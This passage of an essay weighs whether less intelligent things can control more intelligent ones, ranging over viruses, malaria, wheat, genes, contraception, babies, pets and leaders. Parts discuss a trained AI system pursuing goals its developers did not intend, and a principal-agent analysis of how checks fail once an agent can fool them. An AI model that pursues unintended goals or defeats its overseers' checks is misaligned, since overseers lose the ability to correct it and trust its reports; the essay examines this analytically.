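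B/Yamagata, one of the two lineages of influenza B, may have disappeared without anyone trying to eradicate it. *Influenza B Vaccines* reports that nobody has confirmed a case since March 2020. The timing suggests that the measures against covid eliminated it. Flu spreads less easily than the coronavirus, so the same measures reduced it more. If each case of flu normally infects 1.3 people, a 70 per cent cut in contacts lowers that to 0.39, and after ten rounds of infection fewer than one case remains for every 10,000 at the start. Influenza B also has no animal population to return from. The WHO has advised leaving B/Yamagata out of flu vaccines since the 2024–25 northern winter.

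The measures may not be the only reason B/Yamagata disappeared. *Molecular Epidemiology and Genetic Diversity of Influenza B Viruses* found that the lineage had vanished from samples in Japan by May 2018 and in Myanmar by October that year, well before the pandemic, though it was still present elsewhere in 2019. The Victoria lineage survived the same lockdowns, and *Post-disappearance scenarios* suggests that B/Yamagata already spread less easily. Several countries have reported B/Yamagata cases since 2020, but nobody has confirmed them, and according to *A comprehensive review of influenza B virus, its biological and clinical aspects*, it was still too early in 2024 to call the lineage extinct.

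Even if the lockdowns did wipe out B/Yamagata, people did not control it, because nobody was targeting it or adjusting the measures in response to it. Intelligent beings can destroy something without controlling it, and a virus can likewise cause theatres to close without controlling their audiences.

### Variants, resistance and malaria

The coronavirus is still here. In late 2021 the Omicron variant infected many people whose vaccinations or earlier infections had protected them against older variants. Manufacturers have since changed their vaccines several times to keep up with new variants. *Types of data requested to inform December 2026 COVID-19 vaccine antigen composition* (2026) describes the data the WHO was collecting for another review that month.

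The COVID variant PJ.2.1 rose from 1 per cent of the virus sequences that laboratories submitted worldwide in mid-August 2026 to 11.6 per cent in early October, according to IBTimes UK's *New COVID Variant* (2026). WHO's *Risk Evaluation for SARS-CoV-2 Variant Under Monitoring* found that the variant evaded antibodies only slightly better than other current variants, and that blood serum from people with recent vaccines still neutralised it in the laboratory. WHO rates the added risk as low, though with low confidence.

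Malaria is a better example of a mindless opponent that people have failed to beat. It comes from a single-celled parasite that mosquitoes carry between people. In 2024 there were about 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths, slightly more than the year before. WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025) describes how two earlier treatments, chloroquine and sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, failed. Artemisinin replaced them as the basis of treatment, but at least eight African countries now have confirmed or suspected partial resistance to it. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) lists four where it is confirmed: Eritrea, Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania.

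The ICIR's *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000* (2026) reports that mosquitoes have also become resistant to pyrethroids, the usual insecticide on bed nets, in 48 of the 53 countries that sent data. Some parasites have lost the gene for the protein that common rapid tests detect, so a patient can have malaria and test negative. This change spread without any intent to deceive doctors, because the parasites that the tests missed were more likely to escape treatment and spread.

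Malaria persists partly because efforts to control it lack money and organisation. WHO has certified 47 countries as malaria-free, including Egypt, where the disease dates back to ancient times, in 2024. Even the worst-affected countries can make progress. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) reports that cases in Burkina Faso fell by 32 per cent and deaths by 44 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

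Measles has returned to some countries because people left gaps in vaccination. The virus did not have to outwit anybody or even change, and the vaccine still works. *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (Africanews, 2026) puts deaths in 2025 at 72,000, down 91 per cent since 2000. But only 77 per cent of children got their second dose, and 59 countries had large or disruptive outbreaks, including 11 that had once been free of the disease.

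Malaria shows that being more intelligent than something does not guarantee control over it. It does not show that malaria controls people, any more than a prisoner's repeated escapes show that he runs the prison. The example therefore counts against a claim Hinton might be tempted to make, that the more intelligent party usually gets its way, but not against his first premise, which is about the less intelligent party.

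### A beetle that got round crop rotation

Farm pests follow much the same pattern. A swarm of desert locusts can strip a field in hours, and farmers respond by beating pans, lighting fires and calling for aircraft to spray the locusts. The swarm has a huge effect on what farmers do that day, but everything they do in response is meant to get rid of it.

The western corn rootworm is a beetle that lays its eggs in maize fields, where the larvae hatch the following spring and eat the roots. Farmers in the American Midwest used to control it by alternating maize with soya beans each year, so that the larvae hatched among plants they could not live on. By the 1990s many beetles in Illinois and Indiana were laying their eggs in soya fields, which would be maize by the time the larvae hatched. This change required no planning by the beetles. Rotation killed the offspring of beetles that stayed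 in the maize, so those that laid their eggs elsewhere left more descendants.

The rootworm now fits the farmers' routine, but the farmers did not choose that routine to benefit the rootworm, and they can change it again. Many went back to insecticides or planted maize with a built-in toxin, and the rootworm has since become resistant to some of those too.

### Whether wheat domesticated people

Crops are a harder case, because people help them spread. In *Sapiens* (2014), the historian Yuval Noah Harari writes of wheat: "We did not domesticate wheat. It domesticated us." Ten thousand years ago, wheat was one wild grass among many in the Middle East. It now covers more than 200 million hectares, and people clear stones, pull weeds and carry water for it. The journalist Michael Pollan made a similar argument about apples, tulips, cannabis and potatoes in *The Botany of Desire* (2001). He suggests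 that a bee may think it is helping itself to nectar while the flower uses it to move pollen, and that a gardener planting potatoes may be in the same position. Pollan argues that natural selection can favour plants that appeal to people, just as it favours flowers that appeal to bees, though he knows that potatoes have no intentions.

Archaeology gives this view some support. In many regions, the skeletons of early farmers have more tooth decay and more signs of poor nutrition than those of the foragers before them, so farming did not clearly make people better off. Wild wheat drops its grains when they ripen, while domesticated wheat holds on to them until somebody threshes it. Early farmers seem to have caused this change without planning to, because harvesting and sowing favoured the plants whose grains were still there at harvest. In *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?* (2006), Ken-ichi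 Tanno and George Willcox found from ancient remains that the change took more than a thousand years, much longer than a deliberate breeder would have needed.

The same change is also the best evidence against Harari. A wheat plant that holds on to its grains can hardly sow itself, so it depends on people to survive, but people can manage without wheat. *Did Neolithic farming fail?* (Stevens and Fuller, 2012) argues that people in Britain largely abandoned cereals a few centuries after adopting them, and relied on livestock and hazelnuts for more than a thousand years. Farmers also replace one kind of wheat with another when it suits them. In the 1960s, many farmers in India and Pakistan switched from tall varieties to new short-stemmed ones within a few years.

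The skeletons are also less decisive evidence than they seem. Marks of hardship on a bone can mean that the person survived an illness long enough for the bone to show it, whereas someone who died quickly would leave an unmarked skeleton. Biologists commonly define domestication as one species managing another's reproduction and care to secure something the first species needs. By that definition people domesticated wheat, and wheat did not domesticate people, because it does not manage human reproduction.

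Harari's better argument is that farming was hard to stop. It fed more children, and once a village had grown, some of them would have starved if it had gone back to foraging. Each generation worked a little harder. The farmers lost options, but wheat did not gain what they lost. Villages that grew rice in China and maize in Mexico were caught in the same way, so the need to feed more people kept them farming, and any productive crop would have had the same effect. These villagers fit Chin and colleagues' warning that people can lose control without anything else gaining it.

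Wheat still comes closer than the coronavirus to what Withers needed. It made a difference, people's response helped it spread, and that response has lasted for thousands of years. It falls short mainly on feedback, because a farmer who notices a poor harvest chooses different seed, and next year's wheat is the result of his choice.

### Counting viruses and wheat as actors

Some scholars would say this way of assigning control is mistaken. Actor-network theory, which the French sociologists Bruno Latour and Michel Callon helped develop in the 1980s, treats both people and things as participants in events. For Latour, an actor is "any thing that does modify a state of affairs by making a difference". One of his examples is a car whose seat belt straps the driver in when the door closes. The engineer, the belt and the driver all contribute to the driver being belted in, so a sociologist who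 considered only the people would miss part of the explanation.

The American political theorist Jane Bennett holds a related view, often called new materialism. In *Vibrant Matter* (2010) she discusses the blackout of August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in North America. She attributes it to a collection of things, including electricity, overloaded wires, a brush fire, power companies and the rules they worked under. None of them was in command, and she thinks agency belongs to the whole collection.

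The pandemic seemed to prove right the thinkers who, like Bruno Latour, count non-human things as actors. In April 2020, Koray Caliskan and Donald MacKenzie complained in Eurozine that social science textbooks had hardly mentioned viruses, even though all the world's coronaviruses, which would not fill a lorry, had shut a third of humanity indoors. They called the virus an actor while granting that it intended nothing. Wulff (2024), in *Traces of anti-programs against COVID-19*, applied Latour's ideas to Swedish fashion shops. She describes the spread of the virus as a "program of action" and the shops' warning signs and hand sanitiser as parts of "anti-programs" against it, which makes the sanitiser an actor too.

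One objection is that this view treats influence as control. If making a difference is enough to count as an actor, then rain and falling slates are actors too. The Swedish human ecologist Andreas Malm also objects, in *The Progress of This Storm* (2018), that attributing agency so widely makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. People, not the coal itself, decided to power factories with coal, and they could have done otherwise.

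Defenders reply that they never claimed things control people. Latour said that objects do not act in place of people in his theory. An object can allow, encourage, block or forbid something without fully causing it, and he wanted sociologists to find out which of these it does instead of ignoring it. Defenders can add that human control always depends partly on things. A driver can steer round a bend only because the tyres grip and the road is dry, so explaining the turn by her actions alone leaves out most of what happened.

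This answers the charge of confusion well, but it doesn't help Withers. If calling the virus an actor means only that it made a difference, Hinton can agree and still ask his question. Wulff herself writes that the virus did not cause the lockdowns, and that those who wanted to stop its spread drove the fight against it. The driver depends on her tyres, but only she corrects the steering and could have chosen another road.

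## Natural selection and genes as controllers without minds

An infected caterpillar climbs to the treetops before it dies, but nobody chose that destination as a driver would. The virus has no goals, and the caterpillar gains nothing by climbing. If the climbing has a target at all, it comes from natural selection, because strains of the virus whose hosts died higher up left more copies than other strains.

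### Feedback across generations

Suppose that 1 per cent of the viruses in a forest belong to a variant that spreads 10 per cent better per generation than the rest. There is then one copy of the variant for every 99 others, and each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.1. The variant makes up half the population when the ratio reaches 1, which takes

n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 4.595 / 0.0953 ≈ 48

generations. After another 48 it makes up 99 per cent. Nobody watching a few caterpillars would notice a difference of 10 per cent, but selection adds it up. Luck matters more at the very beginning. By a standard estimate from the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, a variant with this advantage that starts as a single copy dies out by chance about four times in five.

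This is feedback in Wiener's sense, because how well each variant spreads affects the mix of variants in the next generation. It can also correct for disturbances. If birds learned to pick dying caterpillars off the treetops before the virus could wash down, strains whose hosts died lower down would spread better, and over the years fewer caterpillars would climb.

However, this correction changes the population of viruses and does not help a virus whose caterpillar has climbed the wrong tree. That virus cannot detect the mistake and redirect the caterpillar. Similarly, cooks copy good recipes more often, so bad ones gradually disappear, but a written recipe cannot adjust tonight's soup if it needs salt.

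Some viruses evolve within a single host. In a patient who takes only one drug against HIV, resistant variants can outnumber the others within weeks. The drug and the immune system provide the feedback by determining which variants multiply in that body. This feedback does not depend on whether the patient went to work, and it would not make him go.

### Effects beyond the body

An organism's phenotype is the set of features that its genes help to produce, such as a beaver's teeth. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that biologists should also count a gene's effects outside the body. A gene that leads beavers to build better dams can spread because of the lake behind the dam, just as a gene for sharper teeth can spread because of the teeth. By the same reasoning, a host's behaviour can be part of its parasite's phenotype. Hoover's team were referring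 to this idea when they called the gene behind the caterpillars' climbing "a gene for an extended phenotype".

Dawkins counted a gene's effect as part of its phenotype only if the effect influences how well the gene spreads compared with its rivals. Beavers' footprints in the mud don't count, because no version of a beaver gene has ever done better because of them. The theatre closures of 2020 don't count either, since no strain of the coronavirus spread by closing theatres better than other strains did. The extended phenotype therefore lets us identify a target even when no party has a goal, because the target is the effect that made the gene spread.

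Dennett went further and said that such effects have reasons, although nobody has them in mind. He called these reasons free-floating rationales. A newly hatched cuckoo, still blind, pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that it will get more food without competitors, but the chick does not know this, and neither did anyone else until biologists worked it out. Dennett thought the reason was still real, because it explains why cuckoos behave this way and predicts what they would do in other nests.

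### Which effect is the target

The philosopher Samir Okasha is more cautious about such language. According to Wilson's review of his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha thinks biologists may treat a cactus as if it grew spines to protect itself, because natural selection has fitted the plant's parts to a single purpose. But he thinks it is usually confusing to treat natural selection itself as an agent.

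In a forest, for example, taller trees get more light and leave more seeds, so trees get taller until all of them spend a lot of energy on trunks and few get more light than when they were short. An agent in charge of the forest would have kept them short. Okasha concludes that no general theory shows that natural selection maximises fitness (roughly, success in leaving descendants), so biologists have to check case by case how close it comes to doing so.

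Genes are poor candidates for agents too, because they do not adapt their behaviour to circumstances. Okasha sees some case for treating them as agents when parts of an organism are in conflict. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, stop the plant from making pollen. This harms the plant but helps those genes, which are passed on through seeds, not pollen. So it makes sense to call the lack of pollen the genes' goal, but not the plant's.

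Wilson doubts that such cases have to be explained in terms of genes rather than organisms. Fire ant workers with one version of a gene called Gp-9 kill queens that lack that version, probably recognising them by smell. A biologist can describe this as the gene eliminating its rival, or simply as the ants killing the queens. The second description is enough to predict which queens die, and in that case the gene is a cause of the killing but the ants do it.

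Even a whole animal's target may not be obvious. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) discusses freshwater plankton that swim up and down as the daylight changes. An experimenter with a lamp can show that the plankton are following the light. But natural selection probably favoured this because it keeps them away from predators, so the state they maintain differs from the benefit that explains why they maintain it. The state and the benefit also differed in Hoover's bottles, where the caterpillars climbed even though climbing could not help the virus.

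Okasha also argues that reliably reaching an end state is not enough to show that a system has a goal. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, even if someone nudges it on the way. But a salmon heading for a stream that has dried up has a goal it will never reach. He thinks the most promising way to tell systems with goals from those without is to ask whether something inside the system represents the end state and helps to bring it about. If that approach fails, people may be projecting goals onto nature, because from early childhood they tend to see purposes where there are none.

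*Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) counts a system as goal-directed if it finds its way to a path from many starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. Even a rock falling down a well is goal-directed to a minimal degree. Something larger outside the system usually directs it. For example, a dung beetle rolls its ball straight away from the dung pile by following the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and beetles got lost when researchers fitted them with caps that hid the sky.

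Evolving populations can qualify as well. Rails, a group of ground-living birds, have evolved flightlessness more than once on the Indian Ocean atoll of Aldabra. Babcock and McShea treat this trend as goal-directed, with the island's ecology directing it. But they deny that the rails' lineage is an agent, because agency requires direction from within. They liken the lineage to a swimmer whom a current carries out to sea, as opposed to one who swims out because she wants to get away from noisy children.

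This suits the viral lineage fairly well, because the lineage can tend towards some state without choosing it. Babcock and McShea's use of "control" is less helpful because they adopt a very broad sense that Dennett attributed to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in which A controls B if B reliably changes when A does. By that definition, rain controls whether people open umbrellas, which is only influence in the sense used here.

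The dispute about agency extends to organisms. *Biological agency*, a paper on recent work in the philosophy of biology, rejects the claim that organisms have a kind of agency that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain. We don't need to settle this to understand the virus, since we can explain how a strain that spreads better becomes more common without any special power of agency.

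### Two formal tests

Computer scientists have tried to make the question of what counts as an agent precise enough to calculate. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing what a system does. A device description lists how it reacts in each situation. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually does what best serves it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

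P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour according to the agent descriptions, averaged over all the goals considered, and D is the same for the device descriptions. If the behaviour had a chance of 1 in 100 under the first and 1 in 1,000 under the second, the system would be an agent with probability 0.01/0.011, or about 91 per cent.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle that follows the walls is easy to describe with a rule about what to do when it meets one, while a triangle that takes the shortest route to the red balloon is easier to describe by its goal. They call their definition relative because the result depends on which goals and rules the observer considers.

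A falling stone is a device by this test, because Newton's laws predict its curved path directly, while saying that it "wants" to reach the ground would leave that path unexplained. A thermostat is almost exactly on the borderline, because the rule "switch the heater on below 20 degrees" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

A single virus particle looks like a device. It drifts until its surface meets a matching molecule on a cell, then enters, and attributing a goal to it would add nothing to that description. The viral lineage is harder to classify. A list of every mutation that became common over ten years would be long and look arbitrary. The goal of leaving more copies is a shorter description, and it correctly predicts that drug resistance will spread where people use the drug. But it poorly predicts the many mutations that become common by chance.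 Without a calculation, one can say only that the lineage looks more like an agent than the particle does.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this method looks only at what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, its behaviour is perfect for stopping the water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy (its way of choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

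Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four. Trying to go left becomes the better choice, with a chance of 0.70. A mouse that learns this over repeated trials and starts going left is an agent by this definition. One that keeps going right, whatever happens, is not.

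Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that its heater now cools the room. The thermostat would still turn the heater on whenever the room was cold, making it colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known what the heater did, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

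The virus particle fails the test for the same reason as the thermostat. If treetops became a bad place for a caterpillar to die, the virus already inside it would have the same effect as before. The lineage would change if a suitable variant existed and the population survived long enough for it to spread. So the lineage passes, somewhat as the thermostat does when its designers are included. But designers can read about a new kind of heater and adapt before anyone gets cold, while natural selection can respond only after some variants have done worse than others.

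Passing this test is also different from controlling something, since the thermostat controls the temperature of the room without being an agent. The viral lineage may be an agent in Kenton's sense, but it does not control any particular caterpillar, because what happens to one caterpillar affects the lineage only through a tiny change in the number of copies, and by then the caterpillar is dead.

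### How genes direct brains

Genes are probably the strongest precedent for something simple directing something intelligent. They cannot see, plan or learn, but they build human brains that can, and they give those brains drives such as hunger, fear and sexual desire.

In *Biomimetic alignment*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller uses the relationship between genes and brains as a model for the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He argues that genes are to the brains they build as people will be to superintelligent AI. DNA is "extremely stupid" and slow compared with an animal's nervous system, yet most animals spend their lives doing things that help to copy it.

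Genes do this without directing each movement. They help to build circuits that treat some experiences as rewards and others as punishments, and the brain learns how to get the rewards. Miller illustrates this with a simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991. Each simulated creature had two networks. One chose its actions and changed as it learned, and the other, which its genes fixed for life, rated how well things were going. In the first generations, some creatures had rating networks that scored running towards predators as good, so they learned to do it better until a predator ate them. The creatures that survived to reproduce had rating networks that happened to score food as good and predators as bad. After many generations, learning made the creatures good at staying alive.

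The judging circuits cannot measure how many descendants an animal will have, because that information comes too late. Many insects die before their eggs hatch. An animal that chose a mate by trial and error would have to wait for grandchildren to learn whether it had chosen well. So natural selection has favoured many separate preferences for things an animal can detect now, such as sweet food or a healthy-looking mate. Miller thinks this collection of specific motives works better than one general desire to reproduce would.

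Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes how this might work in the brain. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns nearly everything from experience, and a steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards. The steering subsystem includes the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature. In a comment on Miller's essay, Byrnes gives the example of a mouse that runs for cover when a dark shape expands overhead, which is how a diving bird of prey looks from below. He thinks the genome specifies the circuit that detects this shape.

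Byrnes guesses that a reasonably complete description of the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines of computer code, though he has little confidence in the number. That would be tiny compared with what a person learns in a lifetime. Nobody can check the estimate yet because, as Marblestone and Payne point out in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, scientists still have no wiring diagram of the reward circuits that shape the brains of mammals. The two-part picture fits what biologists know about hunger and fear, but it is much less certain how well it describes ambition or loyalty.

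Hunger, at least, comes close to passing all five tests. A hungry woman who finds her fridge empty might walk to the shop and, if it is shut, order a pizza. The circuits behind her hunger contain no information about shops or pizza. They respond to signals from her gut, fat and blood, keep her hungry until she eats, and then let the hunger fade. Her intelligence makes this control more effective, because a cleverer person finds more ways to get food. Hunger is also hard to stop caring about, like the pain caused by a Guinea worm.

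People can override hunger, though. In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners starved to death on hunger strike because they cared more about their political demands than about eating. Hunger also controls less of a person's behavior than a human controller would want to. It can make someone go to the kitchen, but even together with the other drives it doesn't determine whether she becomes a nurse or a carpenter.

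Genes respond less to feedback than the circuits they help to build. Cells switch genes on and off all the time, but the sequence of a woman's DNA does not change because she skipped lunch. The circuits that guide her behaviour work like a thermostat that her genes helped to set but cannot adjust in response to what she does.

Hinton could object that this is not one thing controlling another, because a woman's hunger is part of her. Babcock and McShea's example of the swimmer supports this objection. When she swims away from the noise, her own wants direct her, and it would be odd to say that something less intelligent has taken control of her. Normally what she wants does not conflict with what her drives make her want, so the question of who is in control does not arise until people start working against what natural selection favoured.

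### Contraception

Sexual desire evolved because it leads to children. Contraception now lets people reliably have sex without having children, which they could not do for most of human history. The United Nations estimated that 966 million women of reproductive age were using some method of contraception in 2022. In its 2024 population estimates, it put the world's fertility rate at about 2.3 births per woman, down from about 5 in the 1950s. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the rate at which a population replaces itself when few children die.

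South Korea's fertility rate was 0.75 children per woman in 2024. At that rate, 100 Koreans, half of them women, would have about 38 children and 14 grandchildren. If genes control human behaviour so as to copy themselves, that control is failing badly in South Korea.

Contraception is only one reason fertility has fallen. French couples were having fewer children by the early nineteenth century, long before the pill, and people today marry later and spend more on each child's education. These other reasons strengthen the case against genes as controllers, because they show people limiting their families for their own reasons, with whatever methods they have.

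Having fewer children might still pass on more of a parent's genes in the long run if those children were healthier and richer and had more children themselves. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 with records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. Children from small families did better at school and earned more, but their parents ended up with fewer descendants. At least in Sweden, then, natural selection did not favor small families.

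Humans understood the connection between sex and children well enough to break it with contraception while still having the sex they enjoy. The sex drive still works, and people who use contraception still want sex and go to great trouble to find partners. The circuits behind the drive never represented children, just as the plankton's response to light doesn't represent predators.

Natural selection may eventually restore it. People who strongly want children, and not just sex, now leave more descendants than people who don't, and if that difference is partly genetic, the desire for children will spread. But a variant with a 10 per cent advantage that starts at 1 per cent would need 48 generations to reach half the population, which is more than 1,300 years at 28 years per generation. People may have changed the conditions again by then.

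Some writers on AI treat contraception as a warning that a trained system may pursue something other than what its developers intended. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution is too different from training to support that warning. Natural selection could alter only the genome, which specifies the brain's reward circuits and some of its wiring, and each brain then had to learn almost everything from scratch. Training directly adjusts a network's billions of connections, many thousands of times. Developers can also notice when a system has learned the wrong thing and retrain it, whereas no one adjusted human drives when the pill went on sale in 1960.

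Miller warns that an enormous number of animals died because their brains rewarded the wrong things, and that AI developers cannot safely fail that often. Byrnes replies that natural selection solves every problem through a vast number of failures, even problems an engineer would find easy, so the number of failures doesn't show how hard this one is. He agrees that there may be no shortcut to finding good rewards, and considers the question open.

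Someone who accepts Byrnes's division of the brain can reply that Pope is comparing the wrong things. On this view, training is comparable to what a brain learns in one lifetime, and developers are comparable to the genes that set its rewards. Like training, learning within a lifetime adjusts a huge number of connections, and it is very good at finding whatever the reward circuits respond to. The couple who use contraception learned quickly and well how to get what their drives reward, which was never quite the same as having children.

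## Babies, pets and leaders who direct the more intelligent

Contraception lets a couple avoid having a baby, but parents find a baby very hard to ignore once they have one. A baby wants food and comfort and reacts when it gets them, which no virus or gene can do. Cats, employers and dictators also want things from others and notice whether they get them. All of these are therefore more promising answers to Hinton's question than the coronavirus, and the baby is the one he accepts.

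### What a baby's cry does to adults

Bornstein, Putnick and colleagues (2017), in *Neurobiology of culturally common maternal responses to infant cry*, observed 684 first-time mothers at home with their babies in 11 countries, including Cameroon, Japan and Brazil. When the babies cried, the mothers were more inclined to pick them up or talk to them than to kiss, distract, feed or change them. CNN (2017) reports that the mothers reacted within five seconds. They behaved much the same in every country, which suggests that the response doesn't depend on local custom.

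The researchers also scanned the brains of 43 new mothers in the United States. Hearing their own baby cry produced more activity than a control noise in regions involved in preparing to move and to speak. That fits with mothers picking up their crying babies and talking to them, though a scan can't show that this activity makes a mother get up.

People without children react to crying too. In *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct*, Young, Parsons and colleagues (2015) played recordings of crying babies and crying adults to 25 non-parents who were listening for an unrelated tone. The listeners responded to the tone equally fast during both kinds of crying, but their brain activity differed within 100 to 200 milliseconds, which the researchers think is before conscious awareness. The babies' cries were also higher and came in longer bursts, so some of the difference in brain activity may reflect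 the sound itself. Babies' faces may have a similar effect. *A Specific and Rapid Neural Signature for Parental Instinct* found that the faces of strangers' babies set off activity in a brain area linked to reward after about 130 milliseconds, while adult faces did not.

A baby does well on four of the five tests of control. Its crying makes a difference, tends to lead to the baby being comfortable, and stops once it is. The crying is also robust, because the mother keeps trying. If milk doesn't work, she tries a clean nappy, then walks the baby up and down. The baby doesn't have to know what is wrong. Young and colleagues describe early crying as largely a reflex, so the baby's part can be almost as simple as a thermostat's, while the mother supplies the variety of responses that Ashby's law requires.

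Crying gives a baby only narrow control over its mother, though. It can get her out of bed, but it can't make her change jobs or move to another country. It also doesn't guarantee good care. Bornstein and colleagues note that crying sometimes leads to neglect or abuse, and Young and colleagues mention that an adult may respond just to stop an unpleasant noise, which shutting the door would also do. In 1780 the head of the Paris police, Jean-Charles-Pierre Lenoir, estimated that of 21,000 babies born in the city each year, only about 1,000 were nursed by their own mothers. Most of the others went to wet nurses outside the city, where their mothers couldn't hear them cry.

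### Purrs and long looks

Cats may use the same response in people. In 2009 Karen McComb of the University of Sussex and her colleagues recorded ten cats and played the purrs to 50 people. Even listeners who had never owned a cat found the purrs of cats asking for food more urgent and less pleasant than ordinary ones, CBS News reported. The food purrs contained a high-pitched sound similar to a cry, and listeners found them less urgent when the researchers removed it.

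According to the University of Sussex (2009), cats appear to exploit people's tendency to nurture their young. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the listeners rated sounds and did not feed anything. But some cats seem to learn to purr this way when they find that it gets them fed, so they respond to what their owners do.

In 2015 Miho Nagasawa and colleagues proposed that a dog's gaze makes its owner more affectionate, and that this affection makes the dog gaze more. They measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, in the urine of dogs and their owners before and after each pair spent 30 minutes together. Oxytocin rose most in the owners whose dogs had looked at them longest. In a second experiment, the researchers sprayed oxytocin into dogs' noses. Female dogs then looked at their owners for longer, and the owners' own oxytocin rose.

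They also suggested that dogs acquired this loop during domestication, since wolves raised by people did not show it. Wirobski, Range and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs’ increased oxytocin release*. Either way, a dog doesn't affect people quite as a child does. *Pet Face*, a review, describes a study in which women looked at pictures of their own child and their own dog. Many of the same brain regions responded to both, but some regions involved in reward responded only to the child.

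Pets get food and attention this way, but their owners decide nearly everything else. The woman who gets up to feed her cat also chooses its food and decides whether it goes outside or gets neutered. She also limits how it can ask. McComb says in Scientific American's *Manipulative meow* that purring is probably more acceptable than open meowing, which is likely to get a cat thrown out. The cat also can't stop its owner from giving it away.

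### Leading people cleverer than oneself

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks people control those more intelligent than themselves every day. "Most people have no problem leading groups of people who are smarter than themselves," he wrote on Twitter when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, according to Futurism. Politicians, generals and company directors often have cleverer staff, so he sees no reason for people to feel threatened by leading cleverer machines.

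These leaders have a far greater range than babies or pets. A minister can tell her economists to study housing on Monday and pensions on Tuesday. She may not be able to tell whether they have done it well, however, which is an instance of what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal is someone who gives a job to someone else, the agent, who usually knows more about it and may want something different. (This is the economists' sense of "agent", not the broader one used so far.)

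Suppose the owner of a small firm pays a saleswoman a £1,000 bonus in any month when she brings in a new contract. In a bad month she could forge one, at the cost of about £100 worth of trouble. The owner checks a fraction q of the contracts, and for now assume that a check always exposes a forgery. If he catches her, she loses the bonus and something else worth F pounds to her. Forging a contract doesn't pay if

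(1 − q) × 1,000 − q × F ≤ 100

which means that

q ≥ 900 / (1,000 + F)

He has to check nine contracts in ten if she would lose only the bonus, in which case F is zero, but only one in ten if she would also lose a job and reputation worth £8,000 to her.

The bonus gives her a reason to work for him. F is large if he can easily replace her, if other employers will hear what she did, and if a court can punish her for fraud. If the court sentences her to prison, police can take her there by force. None of this requires the owner to be smarter than she is, or even to know how to sell anything.

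But the checks have to work. If she can fool half of them, he has to make twice as many, and if she can fool all of them, no punishment will deter her. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore for the British bank Barings, came close to that position in the early 1990s because he also ran the office that recorded his trades. He hid his losses in a secret account while his managers congratulated him on the profits he reported. By the time they found out, in February 1995, he had lost £827 million and Barings was bankrupt.

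Leaders need fewer controls over staff who share their goals. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, directed the physicists who built the first atomic bomb, several of whom had Nobel Prizes. He had soldiers and censors, but many of the physicists had joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first.

A leader can also lose control to a capable subordinate. In 751 the Frankish king Childeric III lost his throne to Pepin, the official who already ran his government and commanded his soldiers. Childeric had the title of king, but no allies strong enough to defend it.

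LeCun is right that less intelligent people often lead more intelligent ones, and Hinton is wrong that there are "very few" examples if he counts any difference in intelligence. But the differences between these people are small. A minister can follow most of what her economists tell her, and can ask a rival economist about the rest. Courts, voters and other officials also support her, and together they are at least as capable as the people she employs. Her case shows that an organised society can control a person somewhat cleverer than the one giving the orders, which is very different from one mind controlling another that it cannot understand.

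### Slavery and rule by force

George Burt, who also wrote a letter replying to Hinton, gave slavery and political oppression as examples. These are a better challenge than they may seem because, unlike most mothers and employees, the people being controlled hated it and tried to resist.

George Moses Horton, an enslaved man in North Carolina, taught himself to read and sold love poems to students at the state university. In 1829 he published a book of poetry, hoping to buy his freedom. He was probably more gifted than the men who owned him, but he remained enslaved until Union troops arrived in 1865. Tyrants have even made prisoners do highly skilled work. The Soviet engineer Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2 bomber while he was a prisoner of Stalin's secret police, under guards who could not have done the work themselves.

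Neither case involves a difference in kind of intelligence. Individuals differed in the ordinary way, and either the slaveholder or the person he enslaved could be the more intelligent. Slaveholders often falsely claimed that a difference in kind existed and justified slavery. US president Thomas Jefferson, who enslaved hundreds of people, admitted in an 1809 letter that his doubts about Black people's abilities came from what he had seen in his own state, where they had little chance to develop their talents. He added that their degree of talent was "no measure of their rights".

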